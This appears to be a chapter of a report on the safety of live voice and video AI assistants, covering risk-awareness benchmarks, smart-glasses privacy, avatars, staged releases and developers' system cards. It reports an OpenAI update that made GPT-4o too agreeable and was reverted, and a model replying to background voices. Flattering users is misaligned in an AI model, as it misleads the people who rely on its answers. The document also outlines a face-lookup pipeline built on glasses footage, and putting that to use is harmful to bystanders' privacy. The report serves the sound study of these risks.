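An early benchmark for this skill, *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025), used 416 scenarios, presented as either image sequences or text logs. The models had to notice the danger without being asked about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best of 36 models, got 71% of the image scenarios right. In repeated trials, however, the top models missed 45% to 55% of the risks. The researchers attributed this more to unstable reasoning than to missing knowledge. A model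 may therefore know that a pan of hot oil can catch fire but warn the cook only some of the time. The models are now old, so the benchmark's design is more useful today than its scores.

Researchers have since moved from image sequences to streaming video. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) requires a model to choose between giving a warning and staying silent, based only on the footage so far. Human annotators mark a risk window in each dangerous video, and the model must give its first warning within that window and identify the source of the danger. It must also stay silent during videos with no risk.

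*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) tests a wider range of help with a benchmark called P³IBench. One part tests whether a model notices everyday events, another whether it warns of hazards in time, and a third whether it steps in with a useful reminder or correction. Events that call for a response occur at different points in the videos, so a model can't do well by always speaking near the end. The researchers note that earlier video benchmarks rarely tested the timing of warnings.

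*Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) explains that developers designed many video models mainly to process a complete recording and then answer a question about it. A live assistant has only part of the video, and the user may not ask anything. The paper names helping blind people in unsafe places as a possible use and recommends human oversight in safety-critical settings, because false alarms and missed warnings both have real consequences.

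False alarms add up in a live stream. If a model decides once a second whether to speak, it makes 3,600 decisions an hour. Even if it stays silent 99.9% of the time when it should, it will give three or four needless warnings an hour. A user who gets that many while cooking may turn the feature off and miss a later warning about a real danger.

Delay is the other difficulty. If a car approaches at speed v, the distance it covers before the user hears a warning is

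d = v × (w + r + s)

where w is the wait for the next picture, r is the model's response time and s is the time it takes to say the first useful word. At one picture a second, w can be as long as 1 second. Artificial Analysis measured 1.18 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Live's response, and saying "Stop" takes about 0.4 seconds. A car traveling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 meters a second) would cover about 35 meters. The response time comes from spoken questions, so the result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that current assistants are better suited to warning about a pan left on the stove than about traffic.

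These three video benchmarks mostly concern users who want to stay safe. *Safety for Whom?* tests users whose spoken requests are harmful, such as someone who wants to hurt a person in view. It argues that earlier first-person benchmarks didn't test harmful speech together with the scene it refers to. For example, "How many of these would it take?" can sound harmless without the video, which shows tablets and somebody else's drink. The paper also cites work in which adding images or other inputs took models beyond what their safety training had covered. A developer would need both kinds of test, since a model that reliably refuses to help a poisoner could still fail to notice an accident.

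### Smart glasses and bystanders

People are less likely to notice a camera in a pair of glasses than a phone pointed at them. Meta began offering a live assistant on its Ray-Ban glasses in December 2024, first to people in its early-access program. During a session, the assistant can see what the wearer sees and answer questions about it without a wake word.

Meta's smart glasses protect bystanders mainly through a small white light on the frame that shows when the camera is capturing. The glasses detect when someone covers the light and prompt the wearer to uncover it. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60 a pair. Meta said that tampering with the light breaks its terms of service, but that rule doesn't help someone who was filmed without knowing it.

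Even when the light works, people can't tell from it whether the wearer is taking a holiday photo or sending video to an AI, or how long anyone will keep the images. The light is also not a request for consent, so anyone who objects has to speak up or walk away, which is harder in a hospital waiting room than at a party.

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that the assistant's own refusals matter little if the video can leave the glasses. They streamed video from Meta's glasses to Instagram, where their software picked out faces and looked them up in the face search engine PimEyes. A language model then helped collect names and other details from the results, and people-search sites supplied home addresses. The students didn't release the software. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the method would work with photos from any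 camera. That is a fair point about the technology, but glasses make it much easier to photograph strangers without their noticing.

Meta has considered adding face recognition to its smart glasses. In February 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal project called Name Tag, which would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's assistant. The company was deciding whether to limit it to people the wearer already knew on a Meta service or to include strangers with public accounts. According to the report, an internal document from 2025 suggested launching when critics in civil society would be busy with other matters. Meta said it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before any release.

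The two versions carry different risks. Recognizing existing contacts could help people who are blind or who have trouble remembering faces, and those contacts could be asked for permission in advance. Recognizing anyone with a public account would let strangers on the street learn the names of people who had only chosen to share photos. In both cases, the software might have to scan every face in view, including those of people who haven't consented, to find the ones it is allowed to name.

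People may also see footage that the wearer thought only a machine would process. The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported in early 2026 that contractors in Kenya who labeled data for Meta had seen intimate scenes from users' glasses, including people undressing. Meta said it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI and filters the data to protect privacy. Workers told the newspapers that face blurring sometimes failed.

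### Live Avatar

Google's Live Avatar sends video to the user by giving the assistant a moving face. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a near real-time visual presence for Gemini's conversations. *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars* (Hale, 2026) reports that it is available to customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's service for businesses, and gives online support as one use. A consumer would therefore see the face on a company's website without having chosen it.

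Google has clearer public rules for another product, personal avatars for recorded videos. Users record their own face and voice, and PPC Land's *Google Vids gains Gemini Omni editing and avatars for paid users only* reports that Google limits each avatar to the account holder's likeness. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* says the company may use the recordings to verify that a real person is giving permission, but doesn't use them to identify anyone. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* says the feature is available only to adults with a paid plan, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

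These rules can't carry over to Live Avatar unchanged. A person making a video of themselves can consent on the spot, but a company would need permission from whoever's face it wanted to use, such as an actor or an employee. Unlike an actor's permission for a scripted advertisement, this permission would have to cover things the avatar may say that nobody has written or approved. A contract would have to settle which subjects the avatar may discuss and whether the company may keep using an employee's face after they leave. Limiting companies to invented faces would avoid most of these problems, as long as someone checked that a face didn't closely resemble a real person's.

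Safety checks also need to cover an avatar's moving face. A nod meant to show that the avatar is listening could be mistaken for agreement, as a murmured "yeah" can, but a transcript wouldn't include the nod. Testers would need to score the face and the words together, paying attention to smiles and nods during conversations about self-harm.

Marking is also harder, because someone can separate the picture from the sound. Removing the audio from a clip also removes the SynthID watermark that Google puts in Gemini's speech, so the video needs its own mark. Google already adds one to the output of its video generator, Veo. The EU's marking rules cover video too, and the AI Act requires companies that use deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of existing people, places or events, to disclose that they are artificial. A bank that gave its support agent a real employee's face would probably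 have to tell customers that the video is artificial, even if the employee had consented.

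## Staged releases and launch restrictions

A developer can't test for every failure, but it can limit how many people an unknown failure reaches. In a staged rollout, it first releases an assistant to a small group, or to everyone with some features missing, and adds users or features as it learns how the assistant behaves. The first users provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, because they use the assistant in their own kitchens and cars. Stopping the rollout is also easier while few people rely on the product.

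### What a small trial can find

Suppose that once in every 100,000 conversations, an assistant treats a suicidal caller's question about tablets as a routine one. If p is the rate of a failure and n is the number of conversations in a trial, the chance of the failure occurring at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 10,000, so the developer would most likely see nothing and go ahead. If a tenth of the 150 million people who use ChatGPT features such as Voice and Dictation each week had one spoken conversation a week, the failure would occur about 150 times a week, or 21 times a day.

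A trial would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and someone would still have to notice it. Users are likely to report an assistant that suddenly speaks in their own voice, but a calm answer about tablets looks normal even in a transcript. If monitoring caught one such case in ten, the trial would have to be ten times larger.

Choosing the right participants can help more than adding participants. Suppose a flaw occurs only in Hindi, where it affects one in 1,000 conversations. If Hindi accounts for 1% of use, the flaw affects one in 100,000 conversations overall. A general trial of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 in Hindi and probably miss the flaw, while a trial of 3,000 Hindi conversations would have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

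Small trials are better at finding common problems than rare ones. A flaw that affects one conversation in 1,000 would occur about ten times in 10,000 conversations. Detecting harms that build up slowly, such as emotional reliance, requires a trial lasting months, however many people take part.

### From a small alpha to a worldwide launch

OpenAI has staged its releases in two ways since 2024. It first gave Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) to a small group of people, but it launched GPT-Live to almost all consumers at once and held back some features.

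| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Voice Engine preview | A few partners |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o demonstration | ChatGPT users, for text and images only |
| 30 July 2024 | AVM alpha | A small group of Plus subscribers |
| 24 September 2024 | Wider release of AVM | Plus and Team subscribers outside much of Europe |
| October 2024 | Realtime API preview | Developers |
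| 12 December 2024 | Camera and screen sharing in AVM | Team and most Plus and Pro subscribers outside much of Europe |
| August 2025 | gpt-realtime and full release of the Realtime API | Developers |
| 7 May 2026 | GPT-Realtime-2 | Developers |
| 8 July 2026 | GPT-Live | Free and paying consumers worldwide |
| 10 September 2026 | GPT-Live-1 in the API | Developers |

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o's voice in May 2024 but released only its text and image abilities that day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). The app's existing voice button still ran the old cascaded pipeline, so users could easily think they were hearing the new model. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, records that three days later OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app promising an alpha "in the coming weeks."

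On 25 June, OpenAI postponed the alpha by a month. *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT Voice Mode Release* (iPhone in Canada, 2024) quotes a company statement that gave work on detecting and refusing certain content as an example of the remaining work. OpenAI also wanted to improve the user experience and prepare its servers for millions of users. The external red teamers were finishing their work at about the same time, so OpenAI could have used their last findings during the extra month.

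The alpha of Advanced Voice Mode began on 30 July, nine days before OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, so the first users started before they could read about the risks OpenAI had found. Eight weeks after the alpha began, OpenAI opened the mode to all Plus and Team subscribers outside the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

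Developers had to wait longer, until the Realtime API preview in October. External red teaming of GPT-4o's API was still under way when OpenAI published the card in August. Obert writes in *OpenAI Realtime API* that when the preview ended in August 2025, developers became able to connect the API to phone systems, send it images and keep data in the EU, but they still had to build tools such as web search themselves.

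OpenAI began rolling out GPT-Live to free and paying consumers on the same day. It withheld video, screen sharing and plugins, and excluded Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Holding back features limits the harm a failure can cause, but not how many people it affects. If GPT-Live had misjudged suicidal callers in some new way, the flaw could have reached users worldwide within days.

OpenAI's two years of experience with AVM by then were a fair reason to skip some early steps. But AVM was turn-based, so that experience did little to predict how a model that listens while it speaks would fail. Agora tested the app after launch and found one such failure, in which GPT-Live replied to background voices.

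### Which restrictions OpenAI lifted

| Restriction | Where it first applied | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | AVM alpha | Still applies in ChatGPT, with more voices |
| No singing | AVM alpha | OpenAI described it as a rule for the alpha |
| Not available in the EU and four neighboring countries | AVM, September 2024 | Lifted on 22 October 2024 |
| No camera or screen sharing | AVM alpha | Lifted in stages from December 2024, but still applies to GPT-Live |
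| No Projects (folders of related chats and files) | GPT-Live, July 2026 | Lifted on 7 August 2026 |
| No plugins | GPT-Live, July 2026 | Lifted on 23 September 2026 |

OpenAI's restriction on voices is its most cautious and has lasted the longest. ChatGPT users could choose from nine voices in September 2024, and OpenAI added more in October 2026, including voices for Hindi, Korean and Mexican Spanish. Two and a half years after the Voice Engine preview, companies that want a custom voice for GPT-Live must still ask OpenAI's sales team whether they qualify. The restriction makes sense because a cloned voice can harm someone who has never used the product.

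OpenAI relaxed its limits on tools much faster. In the GPT-Live card of 8 July, it promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools. Fifteen days later, it let people use ChatGPT Voice in its desktop app to start and coordinate work with the app's tools. On 23 September, it added plugins to ordinary voice conversations and let users of its Work agent request browser tasks by voice, according to a later edition of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

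OpenAI doesn't mention the promised reassessment in its notes on either change, so users can't tell whether it did one. Someone who asks the assistant to reorder her tablets most needs to know whether anyone tested a spoken request that ends in a purchase.

The background model has also changed. OpenAI tested GPT-Live with GPT-5.5. On 9 September, it let ChatGPT Voice use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, six days after it began giving Astra to a limited set of organizations. A stronger model may well give safer answers, but the July scores are from tests with GPT-5.5.

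Developers add some safeguards after launch. GPT-Live can keep a conversation going while the phone is locked or the user is in another app. In August 2026, OpenAI added a check that detects when one of these conversations no longer seems active, asks whether the user is still there, and ends the session if nobody answers. The check also protects people nearby, since a forgotten session can leave a microphone open.

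### How other developers staged their releases

Google also started with a small group. It showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that could see and talk, in May 2024 and let "trusted testers" try it. Gemini Live reached paying Android users that August and a much wider audience in September. By May 2025, Google had made camera and screen sharing free on Android and iPhone.

For developer releases, Google relies on the label "preview," which warns customers that the model may change but doesn't limit how many people can talk to it. *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) announced that model as a preview on 26 March 2026 and described the interface around it as built for production. Any developer could use the model that day. *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Google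 made that model available to developers the day it was announced in September.

Amazon began early access to Alexa+, its rebuilt home assistant, in the United States in March 2025 and opened the service to everyone there in February 2026. Meta introduced full-duplex speech in April 2025 as a demo that users in four countries could switch on, and warned them to expect faults. Anthropic first released Claude's voice feature in May 2025 as an English-only beta in its phone apps.

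xAI offered Grok's voice mode to paying subscribers first, in February 2025, but with personalities that included an "unhinged" one and a sexual one. OpenAI had blocked erotic speech in AVM from the start. A paid launch can therefore keep numbers down while exposing those users to more risk, and it brings in revenue whether or not the developer learns anything about safety.

### Criteria, incidents and reversals

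OpenAI said in June 2024 that the exact timing of its Advanced Voice Mode rollout would depend on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar," according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode*. In the system card that followed, OpenAI didn't define that bar or say what alpha test results it required before giving all subscribers access.

OpenAI's rule for severe risks was the closest thing to a published criterion for expanding access. Under the Preparedness Framework of the time, the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. GPT-4o passed, but the rule set no further condition for moving from a small alpha to millions of people, and it didn't cover voice imitation or bad advice about tablets.

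A useful release criterion for Advanced Voice Mode could have been 300,000 monitored conversations with no confirmed case of the assistant imitating a user's voice. During the eight-week alpha, 10,000 testers could have reached that number by each having 30 conversations, or about one every two days. If detection were reliable, finding no cases would have shown with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1 in 100,000. The actual upper bound would be somewhat higher, because 30 conversations with one person are less informative than 30 with different people. OpenAI hasn't published how many people or conversations the alpha included.

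Developers have some reason to avoid following fixed thresholds blindly. Nobody can set a threshold for a failure that nobody has imagined, and a single terrible case may justify stopping. But developers can still report afterward how large a trial was, what went wrong and why it went ahead.

OpenAI has reported some incidents without giving their rates. When it upgraded Advanced Voice Mode for all paying users in June 2025, it warned of unexpected changes in tone and pitch. It also acknowledged that the assistant still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music, and said it was investigating. OpenAI had built filters to block music in 2024, so either the filters missed these sounds or the company had changed the filters. Releasing an upgrade with a known fault is defensible when the fault is occasional background music, but readers can't tell whether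 OpenAI would also release one with a rare but dangerous fault.

OpenAI has also withdrawn features and updates after release, mostly in text products. In July 2023, it disabled ChatGPT's web browsing, then in beta, because the feature could reproduce the full text of web pages. Browsing returned to paying users almost three months later. In April 2025, four days after announcing changes to GPT-4o, OpenAI reverted an update that had made the model's answers too agreeable.

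OpenAI later explained that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The early stage failed because OpenAI gave more weight to user approval than to the testers' doubts. Voice assistants face the same danger with emotional reliance, since lonely users may give the highest rating to the version that makes them most dependent.

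InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had planned to retire its old Standard voice mode on 9 September 2025 but dropped the plan a day later because many users were attached to the mode and complained. In 2024, the company withdrew the Sky voice over its resemblance to Scarlett Johansson's. Neither decision concerned how a voice model behaved in conversation.

Rolling back a release also requires an older version to return to. Since July, users who disliked GPT-Live have been able to switch to an older mode. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* that OpenAI will retire Advanced and Standard Voice on 11 December 2026, though live video and screen sharing will continue to use Advanced Voice until GPT-Live supports them. People who only want to talk will lose their alternative, and OpenAI will find it harder to withdraw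 GPT-Live quickly if a serious flaw appears.

### Safety or the business calendar

The best evidence that gradual release improved safety is that OpenAI built GPT-Live's production tests from real conversations that AVM had handled badly. It also used AVM's record to choose topics for its synthetic tests.

This supports learning from use more than it supports releasing in stages. OpenAI collected recordings from people who used AVM in ordinary life, and it could have done so without the alpha. Better evidence for the alpha would be a danger that the first users found and OpenAI fixed before September 2024. When OpenAI announced the wider release, it listed custom instructions, memory, five new voices and better accents as improvements. When it announced AVM's retirement two years later, it said it was applying what it had learned from the older modes, and it named more detailed answers, better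 memory between conversations and closer adaptation to each user as goals, according to its *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes.

OpenAI's June 2024 delay is better evidence of caution. The company postponed a new voice feature it had publicly promised, which disappointed paying customers. It said the model's refusals still needed work, but it also cited server capacity in the same statement, and outsiders can't tell whether either problem alone would have caused the delay.

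Capacity also explains the limits on how long people may talk. Since September 2026, Plus subscribers have had up to three hours a day with GPT-Live-1, subscribers who pay $100 a month have had 15 hours, and those who pay $200 have had no limit. OpenAI probably didn't design these limits to prevent emotional reliance, since people can pay to raise or remove them. Even the lowest limit is far above the average daily use of any participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

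Many of the launch dates are consistent with competition between developers. Digital Trends noted that OpenAI widened access to AVM less than two weeks after Google opened Gemini Live to all users. In December 2024, OpenAI launched camera and screen sharing one day after Google launched similar features, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). In September 2026, Google announced Gemini 3.8 Live five days after GPT-Live-1 reached developers. Companies that release products every few weeks will often launch close together by chance. However, OpenAI's December 2024 launch, which also included a Santa voice, was part of a series of daily announcements scheduled in advance. A fixed marketing date makes it harder for a safety team to request a delay.

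Regulation is the most likely reason for the regional delays. A voice model poses the same risk to users in Norway as in Canada, but only those in Norway had to wait in 2024. The list of excluded countries followed legal borders. OpenAI has also held back other products from much of Europe, including ChatGPT's memory in 2024 and its personal agents, called dots, in 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) reports that some Europeans used Advanced Voice Mode early through a VPN, which hides a user's location. The delay may have given OpenAI time to meet legal requirements, but it wasn't a trial of the product in one region before its release in another.

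But competition doesn't explain everything. Google has offered a free live camera for more than a year and a half, yet GPT-Live still lacks one, and OpenAI tells users to switch to Advanced Voice for it. GPT-Live-1 doesn't accept even still images through the API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, although gpt-realtime did in 2025. OpenAI may be waiting for safety tests or may not have finished the engineering, but it hasn't said which.

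## What the published documents disclose, developer by developer

A bank that wants a voice model for its phone line might ask whether the model ever unintentionally imitates a caller's voice, whether it would identify a caller from a recording, and who outside the developer has tried to make it misbehave. Public documents rarely include numbers that answer these questions. The table sorts what developers have published about seven models into measurements ("numbers"), statements without measurements ("description") and pointers to another model's card ("reference").

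| Product | Own document | Voice copying | Identification | Emotional reliance | Video | Red team | Outside testers | Known failures | Updates after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Description | Description | Numbers | Description | Description | Description |
| GPT-Realtime-2, May 2026 | Description | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | No video input | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
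| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Numbers | Description | Description | Numbers | No video input | Description | Description | Numbers | Description |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March 2026 | Numbers, capability only | Reference | Reference | Reference | Reference | Description | Numbers, capability only | Reference | Description |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio, August 2026 | Description | Description | Reference | Reference | No video input | Description | Nothing found | Description | Description |
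| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Numbers, none for audio | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found | Description | Nothing found | Numbers | Nothing found |
| Kyutai's Moshi, 2024 | Numbers | Numbers | Nothing found | Nothing found | No video input | Nothing found | Nothing found | Numbers | Nothing found |

Google's audio cards refer readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which isn't a voice model. The row for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live describes the card as Google first published it. The table doesn't cover the cards for two newer products, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Audio.

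The fullest row belongs to GPT-4o, the oldest commercial product in the table.

### What OpenAI added and what it dropped

OpenAI's GPT-Live card reports 56 safety scores in five pages. Each score measures whether answers were acceptable in a category such as self-harm or hate, and none measures whose voice the model spoke in or whether it named somebody.

In 2024, OpenAI reported evaluating GPT-4o for risks including speaker identification, unauthorized voice generation, copyrighted content, ungrounded inference and disallowed content. The GPT-Live card includes scores only for disallowed content. Red teamers looked at impersonation, identification and sensitive traits, but the results take up only a sentence or two. The card doesn't mention copyrighted audio, although OpenAI had built filters against music for GPT-4o.

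The new categories came from OpenAI's work on text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health after the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It also reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Nine months later, both categories appeared in the GPT-Live card. A text chatbot can also cause every harm that the new tests score, although OpenAI calls them "voice-native" and their prompts reflect how people talk to an assistant.

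One argument for this change is that bad answers about self-harm can kill people and are probably more common than an assistant that starts imitating its user. If OpenAI had time for only one set of tests, it chose the more important one. But it had already built the other set in 2024, so repeating those tests should have taken much less work than creating them.

OpenAI's only stated reason for giving voice cloning less attention is that GPT-Live already followed the rules in the first round of red teaming. That is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but a weaker reason to leave out the result, since a good score would have been easy to publish and let readers check the claim.

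The two cards also can't show whether ChatGPT's voice became safer between 2024 and 2026. They use different tests, and OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. The "AVM" column in the GPT-Live card therefore describes Advanced Voice Mode as it was in 2026.

Some relevant facts are public but missing from the card. In its launch announcement, reposted on a Windows forum as *OpenAI News*, OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in certain languages. These flaws matter for safety if they make a warning harder to understand. Three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI updated the announcement to disclose its audio watermark.

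The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* publishes developers' answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risk, under a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries started. OpenAI's answers also refer readers to the 2024 GPT-4o card for a detailed description of its red teaming. The card describes that testing well, but GPT-Live works differently and had different testers.

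### GPT-Live after July

GPT-Live has changed since OpenAI wrote its card. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* advertised phone support, better behavior in long sessions and the option of using a third-party model in the background. Each of these changes could affect safety, and none was available to customers when OpenAI published its scores in July.

GPT-Live-1.1 has been available to Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October, and OpenAI opened it to developers on 20 November, Beijing time, according to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI says the model recognizes letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better. More reliable recognition could prevent a dangerous mistake when a caller reads out a prescription number or a dose.

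OpenAI gave this model its own system card, which is good practice because even a modest upgrade can change how a model refuses requests or handles interruptions.

### Whether GPT-Realtime-2 has a card

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 to developers in May 2026, two months before GPT-Live. It is unclear whether the company published a system card for the model. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that a card was released at launch and that the model's safety classification "stays at Medium".

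There are good reasons to doubt the report. OpenAI dropped the "medium" level from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in the GPT-Live card it considers only whether a model could reach "High". Handy AI also describes the voices Cedar and Marin as new, but OpenAI introduced them with gpt-realtime in August 2025. The newsletter may have mixed up details from different launches. OpenAI's launch post doesn't mention a card.

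That post's safety section has three short paragraphs on live classifiers, usage rules and data privacy, and contains no test results. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that the model improved on its predecessor by 15.2% on one capability benchmark and 13.8% on another.

The missing scores matter because a company can use GPT-Realtime-2 to build an assistant that discusses a customer's photo aloud, yet there is no published figure on how safely the model does so. OpenAI describes the model's reasoning as comparable to GPT-5's, and OpenAI's *gpt-realtime-2* lists images as well as speech among the model's inputs.

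A company that buys the model from Microsoft may not learn more. Microsoft Azure's *gpt-realtime-2*, the catalogue page for the version Microsoft hosts, lists OpenAI as both publisher and author. The attribution is accurate, and it makes OpenAI's silence more important because a customer would expect the model's author to have tested it.

### Where Google's references lead

Google issues cards for its audio models more regularly than OpenAI does, but the content of those cards is weak. Google DeepMind's index lists three from 2026, for the 3.1 Flash, 3.5 and 3.8 audio families. They cover some models that Google sells mainly to developers.

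The March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live reports 18 scores, including those of competing models, and all of them measure capability. Two outside firms, Scale AI and Artificial Analysis, ran two of the three benchmarks for Google DeepMind, which makes those results more credible. Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the same kind of testing.

Even this part of the card seems to contain a mistake, in its description of the benchmark Big Bench Audio. Google says the benchmark tests skills such as captioning sounds and identifying accents, but its own chart labels the results "speech reasoning", and OpenAI also describes the benchmark as a test of complex reasoning. Readers who trust Google's description might think the model has a published score for identifying accents, which OpenAI treats as a sensitive trait.

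The March card refers readers to the card for the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, for eight subjects, from architecture to risks and mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a model that accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. It also mentions audio as part of the training data, but it doesn't cover copied voices, interruptions or anything else that can go wrong when a model speaks.

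The card does report safety results, as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Safety, text questions | −10.4% |
| Safety, several languages | +0.2% |
| Safety, questions with images | +3.1% |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9% |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7% |

For the three safety tests, a minus sign appears to mean fewer violations, because Google labels the increases "non-egregious" and says its staff reviewed the losses by hand and found them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or not serious. None of the tests used audio.

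Google also doesn't give the starting rate of unsafe answers. A fall of 10.4 percentage points could take a model from 12% unsafe answers to 1.6%, or from 50% to 39.6%, and the second model would still be too unsafe to use on a crisis line.

Google's account of its human red teaming is brief too. Specialist teams from outside the model's development group found "no egregious concerns", and the model met the company's launch thresholds for child safety. Google doesn't publish the thresholds or the number of attempts.

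In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google names two main risks, jailbreaks and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". The second bears directly on live assistants because spoken conversations usually have many turns. A developer building on the live model would want to know how quickly its safety declines during a call. The live model's card reports how well the model follows instructions over several turns, with a best benchmark score of 36.1%, but not whether it stays safe over several turns.

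Google DeepMind's August card for the 3.5 audio models discloses more about the voice itself. It lists voices that shift or get stuck, difficulty detecting the language of people with non-native accents when translating, and, in one setting, errors in the translator's speech caused by background noise. A hospital could use these warnings when deciding whether to use the translator for a consultation.

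In other respects the August card discloses less than the March one. The March card at least lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent. The August card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the policies as well, and that card was nine months old by then.

For severe risks, Google's and OpenAI's cards both rely on tests of stronger models. Google argues that if Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't reach a dangerous level of ability, a less capable live model is unlikely to. OpenAI reasons similarly about GPT-Live. This reasoning is sound for biological weapons but not for voice copying, because a model that can only write can't copy a voice, however capable it is.

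Cards for non-audio models also contain references of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for the model's architecture, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Such a chain does little harm when every model in it writes text, but in the audio cards it leads from a model that speaks to one that doesn't.

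### How Google revises its cards

Google announced its newest live models on 15 September in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). Two text-to-speech models followed on 23 September in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026), which describes them as Google's most expressive audio models yet. Google updated the shared card for all four models the next day.

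Google seems to have a habit of adding models to existing cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) covered only the translator in June but also covered two transcription models by August. The March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live became a card for "Flash Live, TTS" in April.

This keeps related information together, but the index gives only the date of the latest revision. A company that approved a model after reading its card in June can't tell from the index whether Google has since added a model, corrected an error or reported a new risk. A list of changes at the top of each card would solve this and would take very little work.

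Sharing a card also makes it harder to see which risks apply to which model. A text-to-speech model reads out what someone else wrote, so the main risk is that people misuse the voice. A live model also chooses its own words, so what it says is a risk too.

### Amazon, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

In April 2025, Amazon gave its first Nova Sonic speech model its own technical report, which also served as a model card. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said at launch that the model had built-in content moderation and watermarking. To rely on these safeguards, customers would also need detection and false alarm rates, such as those OpenAI gave for GPT-4o's voice-match classifier.

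Meta's research describes a wider range of voice safeguards than companies usually describe for their products. Its 2023 paper on Seamless, a family of speech translation models, reports the models' capabilities alongside red teaming, tests for gender bias and for toxic words added in translation, and an inaudible watermark. Those tests would cover only part of what Meta's talking assistant can do, because translation models don't promote opinions of their own or provide companionship.

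xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. The card concentrates on harmful requests, honesty and dangerous capabilities in text. Such tests are useful for a voice assistant that runs on the same model, but they wouldn't show what happens when the product gives that model a flirtatious voice and an affection score, as xAI did with Ani that summer.

Anthropic's card for Claude 4 is about 120 pages long and came out in the same month as the beta of Claude's voice feature. It is far more detailed than OpenAI's card for GPT-Live, but it mostly covers typed conversations and tasks in which the model acts for the user. How much of it applies to speech depends on how the voice feature is designed. If a separate program reads the model's text aloud, tests of that text cover what the model says but miss errors in transcribing the user's speech and in speaking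 the reply.

Microsoft publishes transparency notes for its speech services. It restricts custom synthetic voices to approved customers and requires the voice talent's consent. In 2025 it released VibeVoice, an open text-to-speech system, with an audible disclaimer and a watermark. Within weeks it disabled the code repository after finding that people had used the tool in ways it hadn't intended. Microsoft disclosed the withdrawal but not how often the misuse had occurred.

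### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models often publish the kinds of figures OpenAI dropped, but they present them as achievements. Nvidia's paper on PersonaPlex reports how closely the model's output resembles a voice sample the user supplies, with a higher score being better. OpenAI treated the same resemblance as a failure in GPT-4o when the sample was the user's own voice.

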